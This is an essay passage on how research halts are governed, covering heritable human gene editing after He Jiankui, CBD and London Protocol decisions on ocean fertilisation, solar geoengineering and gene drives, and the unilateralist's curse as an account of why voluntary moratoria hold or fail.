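*Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* recounts that in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two others under Article 336 of China's Criminal Law, which forbids practising medicine without a licence. The court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. Because the charge depended on the defendants' lacking a licence, it presumably would not have worked against a licensed fertility doctor who changed a child's genes.

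Chinese legislators then closed that gap. Article 1009 of the Civil Code, which they adopted in May 2020, requires research on human genes and embryos to follow the law and not endanger health, offend ethics or harm the public interest. An amendment to the Criminal Law, in force since 1 March 2021, created a crime of illegally editing or cloning embryos, which covers anyone who implants an edited human embryo in a person or an animal. The government also set up a national ethics committee for science and technology and revised the rules for ethical review in 2023.

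Zou and colleagues still see weaknesses. Several agencies share responsibility for genome editing and none clearly leads, so each may assume that another is watching. The rules on assisted reproduction date from 2001. Zou and colleagues also find the tone of the July 2024 ethical guidelines more supportive of innovation than before. The guidelines call any clinical research on heritable editing irresponsible and forbid it for now, but they allow officials to consider it once researchers have resolved the safety problems and there is broad social consensus.

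Nobody can tell whether a specific criminal offence would have deterred He. As of May 2025, Greely knew of no public work close to human use, though he thought some might be going on in secret. Greely also gave reasons other than the law for the lack of activity, including the weak medical case and the lack of profit. The case of the Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov is better evidence that legal controls can work. Rebrikov said publicly that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but had not gone ahead because the Russian authorities had not given approval.

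He Jiankui, who has left prison, says the children are healthy. Nobody has verified his claim, and Wits University notes that there is no proof the edit protects them from HIV. The only births that could have provided evidence about edited children have provided very little so far, partly because the experiment took place outside any system for following up the children.

### Three calls for a moratorium

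In 2015 Huang Junjiu and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University published the first attempt to edit human embryos. They tried to alter the gene behind β-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, in embryos that fertility clinics had discarded as unable to develop. Many Western scientists still objected. The Chinese bioethicist Qiu Renzong defended the work, arguing that editing embryos should be allowed in the laboratory but not for reproduction.

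The organisers of the December 2015 summit took a similar position, calling it "irresponsible" to make gene-edited children before researchers had solved the safety problems and there was broad consensus, but they set no date for a review. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It*, a review of dozens of such statements, finds that most opposed heritable editing at the time and some favoured a moratorium.

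Four months after He's announcement, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries published Lander, Baylis and colleagues, in *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*. Qiu was among them. So were two leading CRISPR researchers, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, and Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 call on recombinant DNA. They proposed two stages:

1. For a fixed period, no country would allow anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Genetic Literacy Project's *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) quotes their suggestion that five years "might be appropriate".
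2. After that, each country could make its own choice about particular uses. It would first have to give public notice and discuss its plans openly with others. It would also need a compelling medical case and a consensus in its own society.

The proposed moratorium exempted laboratory research on embryos and the editing of cells that patients do not pass on to their children. European Scientist's *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable gene editing* reports that the scientists preferred voluntary national pledges to a treaty. The NIH and a European society for reproductive medicine supported the proposal.

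In May 2025 ISCT, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a trade body with more than 400 members, called for a ten-year global moratorium. Their statement, summarised in the Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), was much firmer about enforcement than the 2019 call. They wanted governments to strengthen legal prohibitions on clinical use, institutions to deny money and academic credit to scientists who broke the rules, and suppliers to restrict equipment and materials.

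They reaffirmed their position that November, after news reports about companies that wanted to edit embryos. This time they said heritable editing must remain off-limits until there was robust governance, a compelling medical reason and safety data covering several generations. Taken literally, these conditions make the moratorium's ten years a minimum, because monkeys take years to mature and a study of several generations could easily last longer.

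| | Summit organisers, 2015 | Lander and colleagues, 2019 | Three gene-therapy bodies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No date set | A fixed period, perhaps five years | Ten years |
| What must come first | Safety, effectiveness and broad consensus | End of the period, then notice, a medical case and consensus in the country concerned | Governance, medical need and data across generations, added in November |
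| Means of enforcement | None | Voluntary national pledges | Stronger laws, and refusal of money, materials and recognition |

The 2025 signatories have expert knowledge of gene editing, but they also have an interest in the outcome. Their members develop treatments that change a patient's own cells without affecting descendants, and the signatories warn in their statement that a premature attempt on embryos could damage the credibility of the whole field. That concern is legitimate and may well be right, but it also gives a company developing such treatments a reason to favour a halt even if it thought the danger to children was small.

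### A pathway instead of a date

The national academies have preferred to set conditions for going ahead. In a 2017 report, the US academies said that heritable editing might one day be acceptable for some serious diseases, under strict oversight. They called for neither immediate use nor a moratorium. A few days after He's announcement, the organisers of the Hong Kong summit judged clinical trials still too dangerous, but said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them.

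The US academies and Britain's Royal Society then set up a commission with members from ten countries. Victor Dzau told *Scientific American* that the commission would advise on whether the technology was safe and how people could use it, but leave the public to decide whether to use it at all. Its report, *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), made 11 recommendations for supervising a move into clinical use.

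A reader of the Hastings Center essay asked what anyone gained by calling the 2019 proposal a moratorium, since it listed almost the same conditions as the academies. Landon Getz, who co-wrote the essay, replied that the academies had begun to ask how to use heritable editing, whereas Lander and colleagues had left open whether any country should use it. Getz also thought the word "moratorium" would give a clearer warning to anyone tempted to follow He Jiankui.

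Getz seems right that the two approaches differ, although they permit the same things today. A pathway gives researchers a list of things to measure, which the 2015 statement did not, and it works well for unintended edits and mosaics. It is less suited to moral objections, because someone who thinks editing embryos is wrong in principle will not expect technical milestones to settle the question. They may also reasonably suspect that once the last milestone is met, the decision to proceed will be hard to resist.

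Jennifer Doudna, another pioneer of CRISPR, objected that a moratorium might last indefinitely and discourage open discussion. Getz and his co-author Graham Dellaire answered that the 2019 proposal was explicitly temporary and would give people time for that discussion. Robert Lechler, then president of Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences, wanted clinical use to remain prohibited, but in the academy's *President's reaction* he called the term "moratorium" unhelpful and said that any fixed period would be "largely arbitrary".

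Later events support Lechler on this point. A five-year moratorium from the 2019 call would have ended in March 2024, when scientists still could not rule out mosaicism in an embryo they hoped to transfer. The case for ten years rests partly on a forecast by Bruce Levine, a former president of ISCT, that the tools to make editing safe will not exist for at least that long. He may be right, but nobody has shown why the period should be ten years instead of seven or 15. Still, a fixed date forces people to review the evidence, and they can then extend the halt. Letting the prohibition lapse automatically on that date would be more arbitrary, but Lander and colleagues did not propose that.

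### Consensus among scientists

In *Germline genome editing* (2021), Kaan, Xafis and colleagues argued that moratoria, national laws and treaties would all fail for related reasons. Countries cannot agree on what a moratorium should cover or on the date or event that should end it. If only some countries join, researchers can move to those that have not. Researchers can avoid national laws in the same way, and laws passed early may be very hard to amend, especially where religious feeling is strong. Treaties take so long to negotiate that the science may have changed by the time governments ratify them, and most states can withdraw.

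Kaan and colleagues propose instead that scientists, clinicians and others directly involved work out what is acceptable at each stage and revise it as they learn more. They call this an "informed adaptive consensus". Medical journals could refuse to publish work that broke it, much as they already insist on common ethical standards, and regulators could adopt it in their rules for clinical trials. Governments could write the consensus into law once it had settled.

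In 2021, for example, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) moved heritable editing from a category of prohibited research to one called "currently not permitted". Some people read the change as a step toward clinical use.

The adaptive approach deals sensibly with changing evidence, but He Jiankui's experiment is a serious problem for it. By 2018, nearly all scientists who had spoken on the subject already agreed that nobody should do what he did. Journals could not have kept the result from becoming known by refusing to publish it, because he announced it himself. Professional pressure works best on people who want a conventional career, and less well on a company that can survive on its investors and customers.

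The proposal also gives most of the influence to people who work in the field. Kaan and colleagues distinguish their consensus from a "broad societal consensus", a phrase they consider misleading because so much of the world cannot take part. Their criticism of the phrase is fair, but it does not show that specialists should decide alone. Dratwa and Prainsack made the opposite complaint about the 2019 call, that it failed to say who would judge when editing was safe enough.

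### Companies and new laws

By early 2026 at least four American start-ups had some connection with embryo editing: Preventive, Bootstrap Bio, e184 Repro and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started Origin Genomics in New York. At launch, the company described itself as solely focused on research, under independent ethical oversight. Its scientists test editing tools on cells from donated embryos that carry disease-causing mutations. Tie hopes to gather enough evidence to persuade Congress to lift the restriction on the FDA.

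Preventive, a San Francisco company, has raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian summary of press reports, says the company has considered working in the United Arab Emirates. The company's founder, Lucas Harrington, says that it has no current plans to implant edited embryos and will publish its results, good or bad, before considering clinical trials. If it does, it could provide some of the laboratory evidence that people calling for a moratorium have asked for. Critics will have to rely on his promise, because no public funder can require the company to publish.

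The companies' supporters include families for whom embryo testing has not worked well. Nicole Ezra carries a mutation that often leads to bowel cancer. NPR reports that she and her husband obtained one healthy embryo after several rounds of fertility treatment but lost the pregnancy. They have since invested in Origin and given it three affected embryos. Another couple had eight embryos with normal chromosomes, but only three lacked the father's mutation for a nerve disease. Editing might let such couples use more of their embryos, though more rounds of treatment might also give them a healthy child.

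Some scientists who accept that editing might eventually prevent rare diseases still distrust the companies. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, told NPR that Origin was giving people false hope and might make a mistake that set back the whole field. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, thinks the companies' real aim is to improve babies. Tie denies having that aim. Alta Charo, a law professor who advises companies and governments, worries mainly that clinics will open in countries with weaker rules.

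Japan passed the main new law of 2026 on 17 July. *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that the law bans placing an edited embryo in the womb of a person or an animal. Violators face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both. The law also covers embryos made from eggs or sperm grown from stem cells. Researchers may still edit embryos in the laboratory, but they must send the government a plan and wait 60 days, during which officials can order changes or stop the project.

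Japan already prohibited reproductive use, but without penalties, much as China had before 2018. The new penalties begin on 24 July 2027, according to UA.News' Ukrainian report *Японія запровадить покарання за репродуктивне редагування геному*. Tsutomu Sawai of Hiroshima University welcomed the law but warned that people might travel to countries with weaker rules. He also said that new safety data or changing ethical views could justify reviewing the prohibition.

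South Africa is still deciding its position on heritable editing. Its research ethics council included a section on the subject in its 2024 guidelines, and Zou and colleagues found the tone more encouraging than in other countries. The council withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates called for wider consultation. The council says that neither the guidelines nor the National Health Act authorises heritable editing as a treatment. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's ban on reproductive cloning also covers editing.

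At the Pretoria meeting, the law professor Donrich Thaldar argued that the constitution's protection of reproductive choice should extend to heritable editing, so that the government would have to justify any restriction. He relied on a recent South African judgment about parents who wanted to choose a child's sex. If a court agreed with him, legislators might find it harder to justify a restriction by citing unknown harms alone. The meeting did not decide whether to allow heritable editing.

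## Decisions by treaty bodies: geoengineering and gene drives

Geoengineering and gene drive experiments can affect people in countries that never agreed to them. Iron added to the ocean drifts with currents, particles released in the stratosphere circle the globe, and mosquitoes carrying gene drives cross borders. Embryo editing poses little risk to other people, even when patients travel to a clinic abroad to get around a national law. States have tried to restrict experiments with cross-border effects through the bodies that run environmental treaties.

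### Why a decision is weaker than a treaty

Under customary international law, a state must take care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm in other countries. Article 3 of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a 1992 treaty with 196 parties, repeats this duty. The duty is too general to settle whether a research ministry should approve a particular voyage or balloon flight, so the parties, who meet about every two years, adopt decisions about specific technologies.

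The treaty binds the states that ratify it, but the decisions are mostly political commitments. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can hold out for softer wording, and the decisions use words like "request", "urge" or "invite" instead of "prohibit". Scientists have to obey a decision only if their own government writes it into national law or grant conditions. To create a new binding duty, the parties must amend the treaty or negotiate another one, and each state can decline to join.

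### Iron in the ocean

In large parts of the ocean, plankton grow slowly because the water has very little iron. If a ship adds iron, the plankton bloom and take up carbon dioxide, and some of that carbon sinks when they die. In the 2000s nobody knew how much of the carbon would stay down, or what repeated blooms would do to other marine life. UNESCO's oceanographic commission, the IOC, reported that commercial groups nevertheless planned to fertilise the open ocean and sell carbon offsets.

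The CBD's parties responded in May 2008 by asking governments to ensure that no ocean fertilisation took place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and a global mechanism to control it. ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering, quotes the decision, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 19–30 May 2008* (2008) called it "strong language". The parties made an exception for small studies in coastal waters, if scientists needed specific data and had assessed the effects beforehand.

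This exception was of little use to oceanographers. Coastal water gets iron from rivers and sediment, and the iron-poor regions they wanted to study are mostly far from land. The American diplomatic cable *08LONDON3181* (2008), published by WikiLeaks, mentions their complaint that the decision could restrict research. It describes the decision as not legally binding but widely viewed as a de facto moratorium.

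Five months later the parties to two treaties on dumping at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996, took a different approach. In a joint resolution, as IISD (2008) reported, they agreed that fertilisation "other than legitimate scientific research" should not be allowed. They did not confine research to the coast. In 2010 they adopted a framework for deciding what counts as legitimate, which works roughly like this:

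1. A national authority checks that the project would add to scientific knowledge, that other scientists have reviewed it, and that nobody will profit directly from it.
2. If the project passes, the scientists assess the possible effects at the chosen site and plan how to reduce and monitor them.
3. The authority consults other countries that might be affected and approves the project only if the risks are acceptable.

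The framework requires scientists to explain what they expect to learn, but it does not require a probability of harm. The ban on direct profit helps distinguish an experiment from a sale of offsets, which patch size alone could not do.

### LOHAFEX and the release off Canada

In January 2009 the German research ship *Polarstern* left Cape Town for the Southern Ocean, where the German and Indian scientists aboard planned to fertilise about 300 square kilometres in an experiment called LOHAFEX. Campaigners said this would breach the CBD decision, adopted eight months earlier at a conference Germany hosted, and Germany's environment ministry agreed. The research ministry told the scientists to wait while outside experts reviewed the environmental and legal questions, then let them start in late January.

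LOHAFEX was clearly not in coastal waters as most people use the term. Its defenders had a better case under the London resolution, though the assessment framework did not yet exist. The two texts supported different conclusions, and because neither was binding, a ministry could choose between them.

The plankton in the experiment bloomed, but small crustaceans soon ate much of the bloom, and little extra carbon sank. The water lacked the silicon that diatoms need for their shells, and diatoms are the plankton most likely to carry carbon into the deep ocean. The result weakened the case for selling offsets from similar waters, and a halt without an exception would have kept people from learning this.

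In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, a company backed by a village on the islands of Haida Gwaii, spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific off western Canada. This was several times the amount used in any scientific experiment. The company wanted to feed salmon and hoped to sell carbon credits. The release became widely known three months later, when a newspaper reported it.

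Canada belonged to both the CBD and the London Protocol. Its officials opened an investigation and searched the company's offices, but apparently brought no charges. The company called its work research, but it had not gone through the London assessment, where its hopes for carbon credits would have counted against it. The parties had written an assessment that could distinguish the two projects, but they could not make a private company undergo it. The German scientists were easier to stop because they depended on a ministry for their ship and money.

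### An amendment waiting for acceptances

In October 2013 the parties to the London Protocol tried to make their rule binding by amending the protocol. Their resolution, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO) publishes, cites a CBD finding that no geoengineering approach yet met "basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability". IMO's *Marine geoengineering* summarises the amendment as prohibiting all marine geoengineering except approved research. However, the prohibition applies only to activities listed in an annex, which currently lists only ocean fertilisation, though the parties can add others.

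The amendment is still not in force. Two-thirds of the Protocol's parties must accept an amendment before it takes effect, and it then binds only those that have accepted it, as the University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol* explains for an earlier amendment. The Protocol has more than 50 parties, so well over 30 must accept. Britain was the first, in 2016, according to IMO, and only a handful have followed. IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (2025) reports that officials were still reminding governments to accept the amendment 12 years after its adoption. The parties' statement from that meeting, published by IMO, mentions a plan to increase ratifications.

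Until then, the London Protocol (2013) resolution keeps the non-binding texts of 2008 and 2010 in place. The parties have not settled how those texts apply to newer techniques. World Ports' *Global Shipping Regulators Warn of Negative Impacts of Marine Geoengineering* describes a working group that is still refining definitions and clarifying which projects the assessment framework covers.

An amendment that lets countries export carbon dioxide for storage under the seabed was also delayed for years. The parties agreed in 2019 that countries could apply it provisionally, and World Ports notes that a growing number are doing so. Some governments wanted to export the gas, so they had a reason to find a way around the delay. But few governments gain anything immediate from accepting a ban on something that hardly anyone in their country is trying to do.

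The amendment would leave gaps even if it entered into force. The United States belongs to the London Convention but not the Protocol, and a company can register its ship in a country that has joined neither. The treaties proposed for AI would have similar gaps if some states stayed out.

### The 2010 decision on geoengineering

In October 2010, in Nagoya, the CBD's parties extended their approach from ocean fertilisation to all climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity, including solar geoengineering, which reflects sunlight. They invited governments to consider a halt until there is an adequate scientific basis and the risks have been weighed. The decision is therefore a voluntary moratorium, although C&EN, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, reported it under the headline *Countries Agree To Ban Geoengineering*. The United States, where much of the research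 takes place, is not a party to the CBD.

The parties again made an exception for small-scale studies, this time "in a controlled setting" instead of in coastal waters. *Conference Of the Parties #17 of the Convention On Biological Diversity* (Roguski, 2026) reproduces the full paragraph, which also requires that studies be justified by a need for specific data, undergo a thorough prior assessment and respect Article 3. The paragraph does not define "controlled". A laboratory chamber surely qualifies. It is less clear whether a balloon that releases powder 20 kilometres up does, because researchers can measure the amount released but cannot retrieve it. A researcher could also argue that the decision does not apply at all, because so little powder would not affect biodiversity.

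Those who welcomed the decision and those who feared it were both thinking about research. Pat Mooney of ETC Group told C&EN that small groups of scientists should not govern geoengineering through "self-serving 'voluntary guidelines'". He was referring to a conference of about 175 people held at Asilomar earlier that year and modelled on the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA. Bart Gordon, who chaired the science committee of the US House of Representatives, opposed deployment but warned on the day of the decision that a research moratorium would be "a step in the wrong direction". He argued that failing to understand the options could itself endanger biodiversity.

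### SCoPEx and the campaign for non-use

Harvard scientists designed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, to release up to two kilograms of a mineral such as chalk from a balloon and measure how the particles spread and reacted with the air. A programme that noticeably cooled the planet might need a million tonnes of material a year, or 500 million times as much, so the direct danger from SCoPEx was tiny. The experiment could have improved how models represent the particles, but it could not have shown how monsoons would respond to a full deployment.

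In 2021 the team planned a first flight in northern Sweden to test the equipment, without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to develop. They were more concerned about what the research might lead to than about the chalk. No treaty body had forbidden the flight, but the opponents persuaded the Swedish Space Corporation, which owned the launch site, to cancel it. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

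In 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and other scholars proposed an international agreement on the non-use of solar geoengineering. They argued as follows:

1. The effects would differ between regions, and nobody can know them well before deployment.
2. The hope of a cheap remedy would weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions.
3. No existing institution could control a global deployment fairly, with a real say for poorer countries.

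Conclusion: governments should promise not to deploy the technology, fund its development, grant patents on it or allow outdoor experiments.

More than 100 scientists took the other side in a 2023 open letter supporting research on solar geoengineering, including small field experiments. Most of them did not want deployment either. They thought governments might face pressure to deploy it as the climate warmed, and would decide in ignorance without research. A government might also need research to recognise and respond to another country's deployment.

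The scientists' position resembles the economists' result that learning never has negative value, but that result assumes a single decision-maker. If research in one country makes it easier for another to deploy, or gives a company something to sell, people who oppose any deployment may be worse off. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether research makes a bad deployment more likely. Neither side has much evidence, though the experience with ocean iron mildly supports the scientists' position, because LOHAFEX made offsets look less attractive.

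The second step of the non-use argument is also hard to test, because governments have been slow to cut emissions for decades without any solar geoengineering to rely on. The third step seems the strongest, since in 2024 governments at the UN Environment Assembly could not even agree on a Swiss proposal for an expert group to study the subject.

Some governments have acted alone. In January 2023 Mexico announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, after an American start-up released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide there without permission. In 2024 Tennessee banned the release of substances intended to alter the weather or sunlight, and Florida followed in 2025 with penalties of up to five years in prison. These state laws are binding and make no exception for research, so as written they are much stricter than anything the CBD has adopted. Some of their supporters believed,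 without good evidence, that aircraft were already secretly spraying the public. The laws cannot stop particles released elsewhere from drifting in.

### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic element that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. It can therefore spread through a wild population from a small release, even if it harms the animals that carry it.

Researchers hope to use gene drives to suppress the mosquitoes that transmit malaria, or to remove invasive species from islands. Suppose a drive works perfectly, costs its carriers nothing and starts in 1% of the copies of a gene in a population that mates at random. The share of copies without it is squared in each generation, so after n generations it is

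0.99^(2ⁿ).

After nine generations, which can take mosquitoes less than a year, the drive is in more than 99% of copies of the chromosome. Real drives would spread more slowly, because they make carriers less likely to survive or reproduce and some insects would be resistant. But an exception for small-scale studies, like the one for geoengineering, would make little sense for gene drives, because even a small release could spread widely.

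Campaign groups asked the CBD's parties for a moratorium in 2016 and again in 2018. The parties refused both times. In decision 14/19, of November 2018, they called on governments to take a precautionary approach and to consider releases only when:

- scientists have carried out a sound risk assessment of the particular case;
- measures are in place to avoid or reduce harm, as appropriate;
- where appropriate, someone has sought or obtained the consent of Indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected.

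The conditions cover experimental releases as well as commercial ones. But the phrase "sought or obtained" could allow a developer to ask for a village's consent, be refused and go ahead anyway. The decision also leaves approval to the country where the release takes place, although the mosquitoes might fly into another. And it asks for a risk assessment without explaining how to assess an organism that nobody has released, which is the problem that led people to ask for a moratorium.

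The parties agreed in 2018 that they needed regular scanning for new developments, and set up a process for it in 2022. According to the campaign group Third World Network, an expert group then assessed five subjects, including gene drives and self-spreading vaccines for wildlife, before the parties cut the process back in 2024. A CBD note of June 2026 records that the secretariat chose the Brazilian Association of Bioinnovation and two industrial training institutes to conduct an independent study of synthetic biology. Opponents could fairly question how independent these bodies are.

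### One vote in Abu Dhabi, and the Yerevan conference

In October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, voted on a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology* reports that the motion lost by one vote. Members then adopted a policy of case-by-case evaluation with 88% in favour. Those who wanted a pause might well have backed this policy too, because they preferred case-by-case rules to none. IUCN decisions bind no country, but they influence what conservationists will support.

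More than 100 scientists and policy experts protested afterwards that "no robust framework exists" to guarantee that releases would not cause ecological harm. Yet a draft of the motion, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), noted that existing agreements and guidance already provide a framework for assessing the risks. Both can be true, because a framework can list the questions an assessor should ask about a gene drive without supplying the answers, and no framework could guarantee no harm.

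Opponents of the pause pointed to the harm it might do. Yacine Djibo, who runs the African health organisation Speak Up Africa, said in The Ghana Report's *IUCN Abu Dhabi Congress Sets New Course* that malaria kills a child nearly every minute and that genetic tools might help. This is a strong reason to treat mosquitoes separately from, say, bees engineered to resist pesticides. A single moratorium on all engineered wild species would cover both alike. GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025) carries the opposite view, that biotechnology lobbyists had won and conservation had abandoned its principles.

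The dispute moved to the CBD's conference in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Preparatory talks in August had left the text on synthetic biology full of square brackets, which mark wording that governments have not agreed on. The draft even bracketed whether an expert group should meet in person. *CBD SBSTTA-28*, by Target Malaria, which is developing gene drives, said delegates at the August talks had repeatedly defended case-by-case assessment.

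Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* reports that the conference adopted decisions on synthetic biology, risk assessment of modified organisms and marine biodiversity. CO-OP4CBD's *From agreement to action* confirms the decision on synthetic biology and also reports one on biosafety. Neither account gives the terms of the decisions, so it is unclear whether governments tightened or relaxed the 2018 conditions or changed the 2010 research exception.

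### What the exceptions for research did

| Decision | Research it lets through | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| CBD, 2008 (ocean fertilisation) | Small studies in coastal waters | Not binding |
| London parties, 2008 and 2010 | Projects that pass as legitimate science | Not binding |
| London Protocol amendment, 2013 | The same, with a permit | Binding on states that accept it, once in force |
| CBD, 2010 (geoengineering) | Small studies in a controlled setting | Not binding |
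| CBD, 2018 (gene drives) | Releases that meet the same conditions as any other | Not binding |

The exceptions did not lead to a rush of large projects presented as experiments at sea, as would be expected if they had made the restrictions ineffective. Oceanographers ran about a dozen iron experiments in the open ocean between 1993 and LOHAFEX, then none for more than a decade. The company behind the one large release in that time, off Canada, never applied to use the exception.

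The exceptions also did little to sustain research. They permitted experiments, but a scientist also needs a funder, a ship or launch site, and an employer willing to face public controversy, and these were hard to find after 2009. The decisions probably contributed by making the subject look illicit, although the disappointing results at sea would have discouraged funders anyway. Solar geoengineering also had little field research until 2025, when ARIA, a British government agency, agreed to fund several small outdoor trials.

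The CBD and London parties made better scientific evidence a condition for lifting or relaxing their restrictions, but they did not commission the field experiments that could supply it. The London parties have relied on GESAMP, a group of marine scientists that advises the UN, to review existing research.

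## Why halts hold or fail, and how they end

A voluntary halt can fail even if every scientist in the field is careful and well-meaning. Suppose some experiment really is too dangerous to run, and n laboratories could run it. Each decides for itself, with a 5% chance of wrongly judging the experiment safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which comes to 23% for 5 laboratories, 64% for 20 and over 99% for 100.

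When any one of several people can act for the whole group, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, even if nobody is selfish or biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Similarly, the bidder who most overestimates a painting's value wins the auction and pays too much. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who did so in 1859 because he thought a few would do little harm.

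### Shared mistakes and vetoes

Laboratories read the same journals, so their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. If they always erred together, the chance that at least one would proceed would be 5%, however many there were. Suppose instead that there is a 4% chance that a misleading study leads every laboratory into error, and that each otherwise errs independently about 1% of the time. Each laboratory still has a 5% chance of error, but the chance that at least one of 20 proceeds is about 22%, compared with 64% if their errors were fully independent.

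Shared mistakes also make voting less useful. If five laboratories err independently, agreeing to follow the majority cuts the chance of a wrong decision from 23% to about 0.1%. If they all err together, the chance is 5% with or without a vote, because all five vote the same way.

The scientists able to do the work may also be more optimistic about it than scientists in general. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who thought a project was a bad idea may have stopped developing the skills for it. Several scientists who once hoped to make mirror bacteria now oppose it, so a vote among those still able to try would leave out some of the best-informed sceptics.

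A scientist who can't consult the others can still allow for the unilateralist's curse by asking what it would mean to be the only one who thinks the work is safe. In one version of the model, both the true value of a project and the errors in judging it follow a standard bell curve. Someone deciding alone should proceed if the estimated value is above zero, but if four people could each act, each should proceed only if their estimate is above 1, which is one standard deviation higher. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, likewise argues that the curse doesn't affect every kind of agent.

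The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. Suppose an experiment needs approval from a funder, an ethics committee, a safety board, a regulator and the owner of the site, and each wrongly refuses 5% of good projects. If they err independently, 23% of good projects will fail to get approval. Requiring everyone's consent helps stop reckless laboratories, but it also lets the most timid committee block a good project on its own.

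Regulators may also refuse too often because of how people judge them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws lessons from three case studies, observes that regulators are blamed when something they approved goes badly but get little credit when it goes well. Hardly anyone holds them responsible for the benefits lost when they turn a project down.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may seem to favour people who acted alone. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who devised the urn problem and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, although most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this concession its main argument. But Bostrom and colleagues say that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse can be real even if past societies were so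 deferential that some extra defiance did them good. Scientists now win prizes for being first, so excessive deference is probably a smaller problem in research than it once was.

### Five conditions

The curse suggests one condition for a halt to hold, that few people can do the work. The cases in earlier sections suggest four more:

- Other people can see the work, so a breach does not stay secret for long.
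- The line is clear enough that an outsider can check whether someone has crossed it.
- Breaking the halt brings little money or fame.
- Researchers or patients have another way to get most of what they want.

| Halt | Few able to do it | Visible | Line can be checked | Little reward | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA work, 1974 | No | Partly | Mostly | No | Partly | Held for seven months |
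| Ocean iron, 2008 | No | No | No | No | Partly | Ignored by a company in 2012 |
| Edited babies, 2015 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, for most couples | Breached in 2018 |
| Mirror cells, 2024 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No known breach |
| Cloned babies, from 1997 | Yes, at first | No | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No verified breach |

These are rough judgements made with the results already known, so the table can't prove that the conditions matter. The recombinant DNA halt is evidence against their importance, because it held even though many laboratories could do the work and the rewards were large. It may have held because it was short. A scientist who expects an answer in seven months gives up much less by waiting than one who expects to wait indefinitely.

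*Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog, surveys technologies that people abandoned or delayed. It finds that restraint was easier when a technology needed years of work with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. States dropped most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or started. A halt can also hold without a law. In England, people went centuries without building mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

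Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, guesses that safety or ethical worries have drastically slowed other valuable technologies, including nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning. Her list also includes vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, because American regulators barred human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. The list shows that successful restraint can be a mistake.

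Surveys like these cannot show how often restraint works. Maas warns that they may miss many cases, because a weapon that is never built leaves few records and gets less attention than one that is. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology was never feasible, when officials in fact gave it up because of its risks or a treaty. But people who compile the surveys are looking for restraint, which biases the sample the other way. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* finds cases through brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picks promising ones to study. When last updated in 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three investigated cases and about a dozen others that were merely plausible. Nobody has counted the attempts at restraint, and 30 successes would be impressive out of 40 attempts but not out of 400.

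Motives are just as hard to establish. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth trillions of dollars a year, but says it is often unclear whether any company or government could have captured such gains. If none could, they had little incentive to proceed.

### Why nobody has cloned a person

Human reproductive cloning is a good test of the five conditions because law, technical difficulty and lack of demand could each explain why there are no known human clones. To clone an animal, scientists remove the nucleus from an egg, fuse the egg with a cell from the animal they want to copy, and place the resulting embryo in a womb. Dolly the sheep, announced in February 1997, was the only lamb born from 277 cloned embryos, according to The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*.

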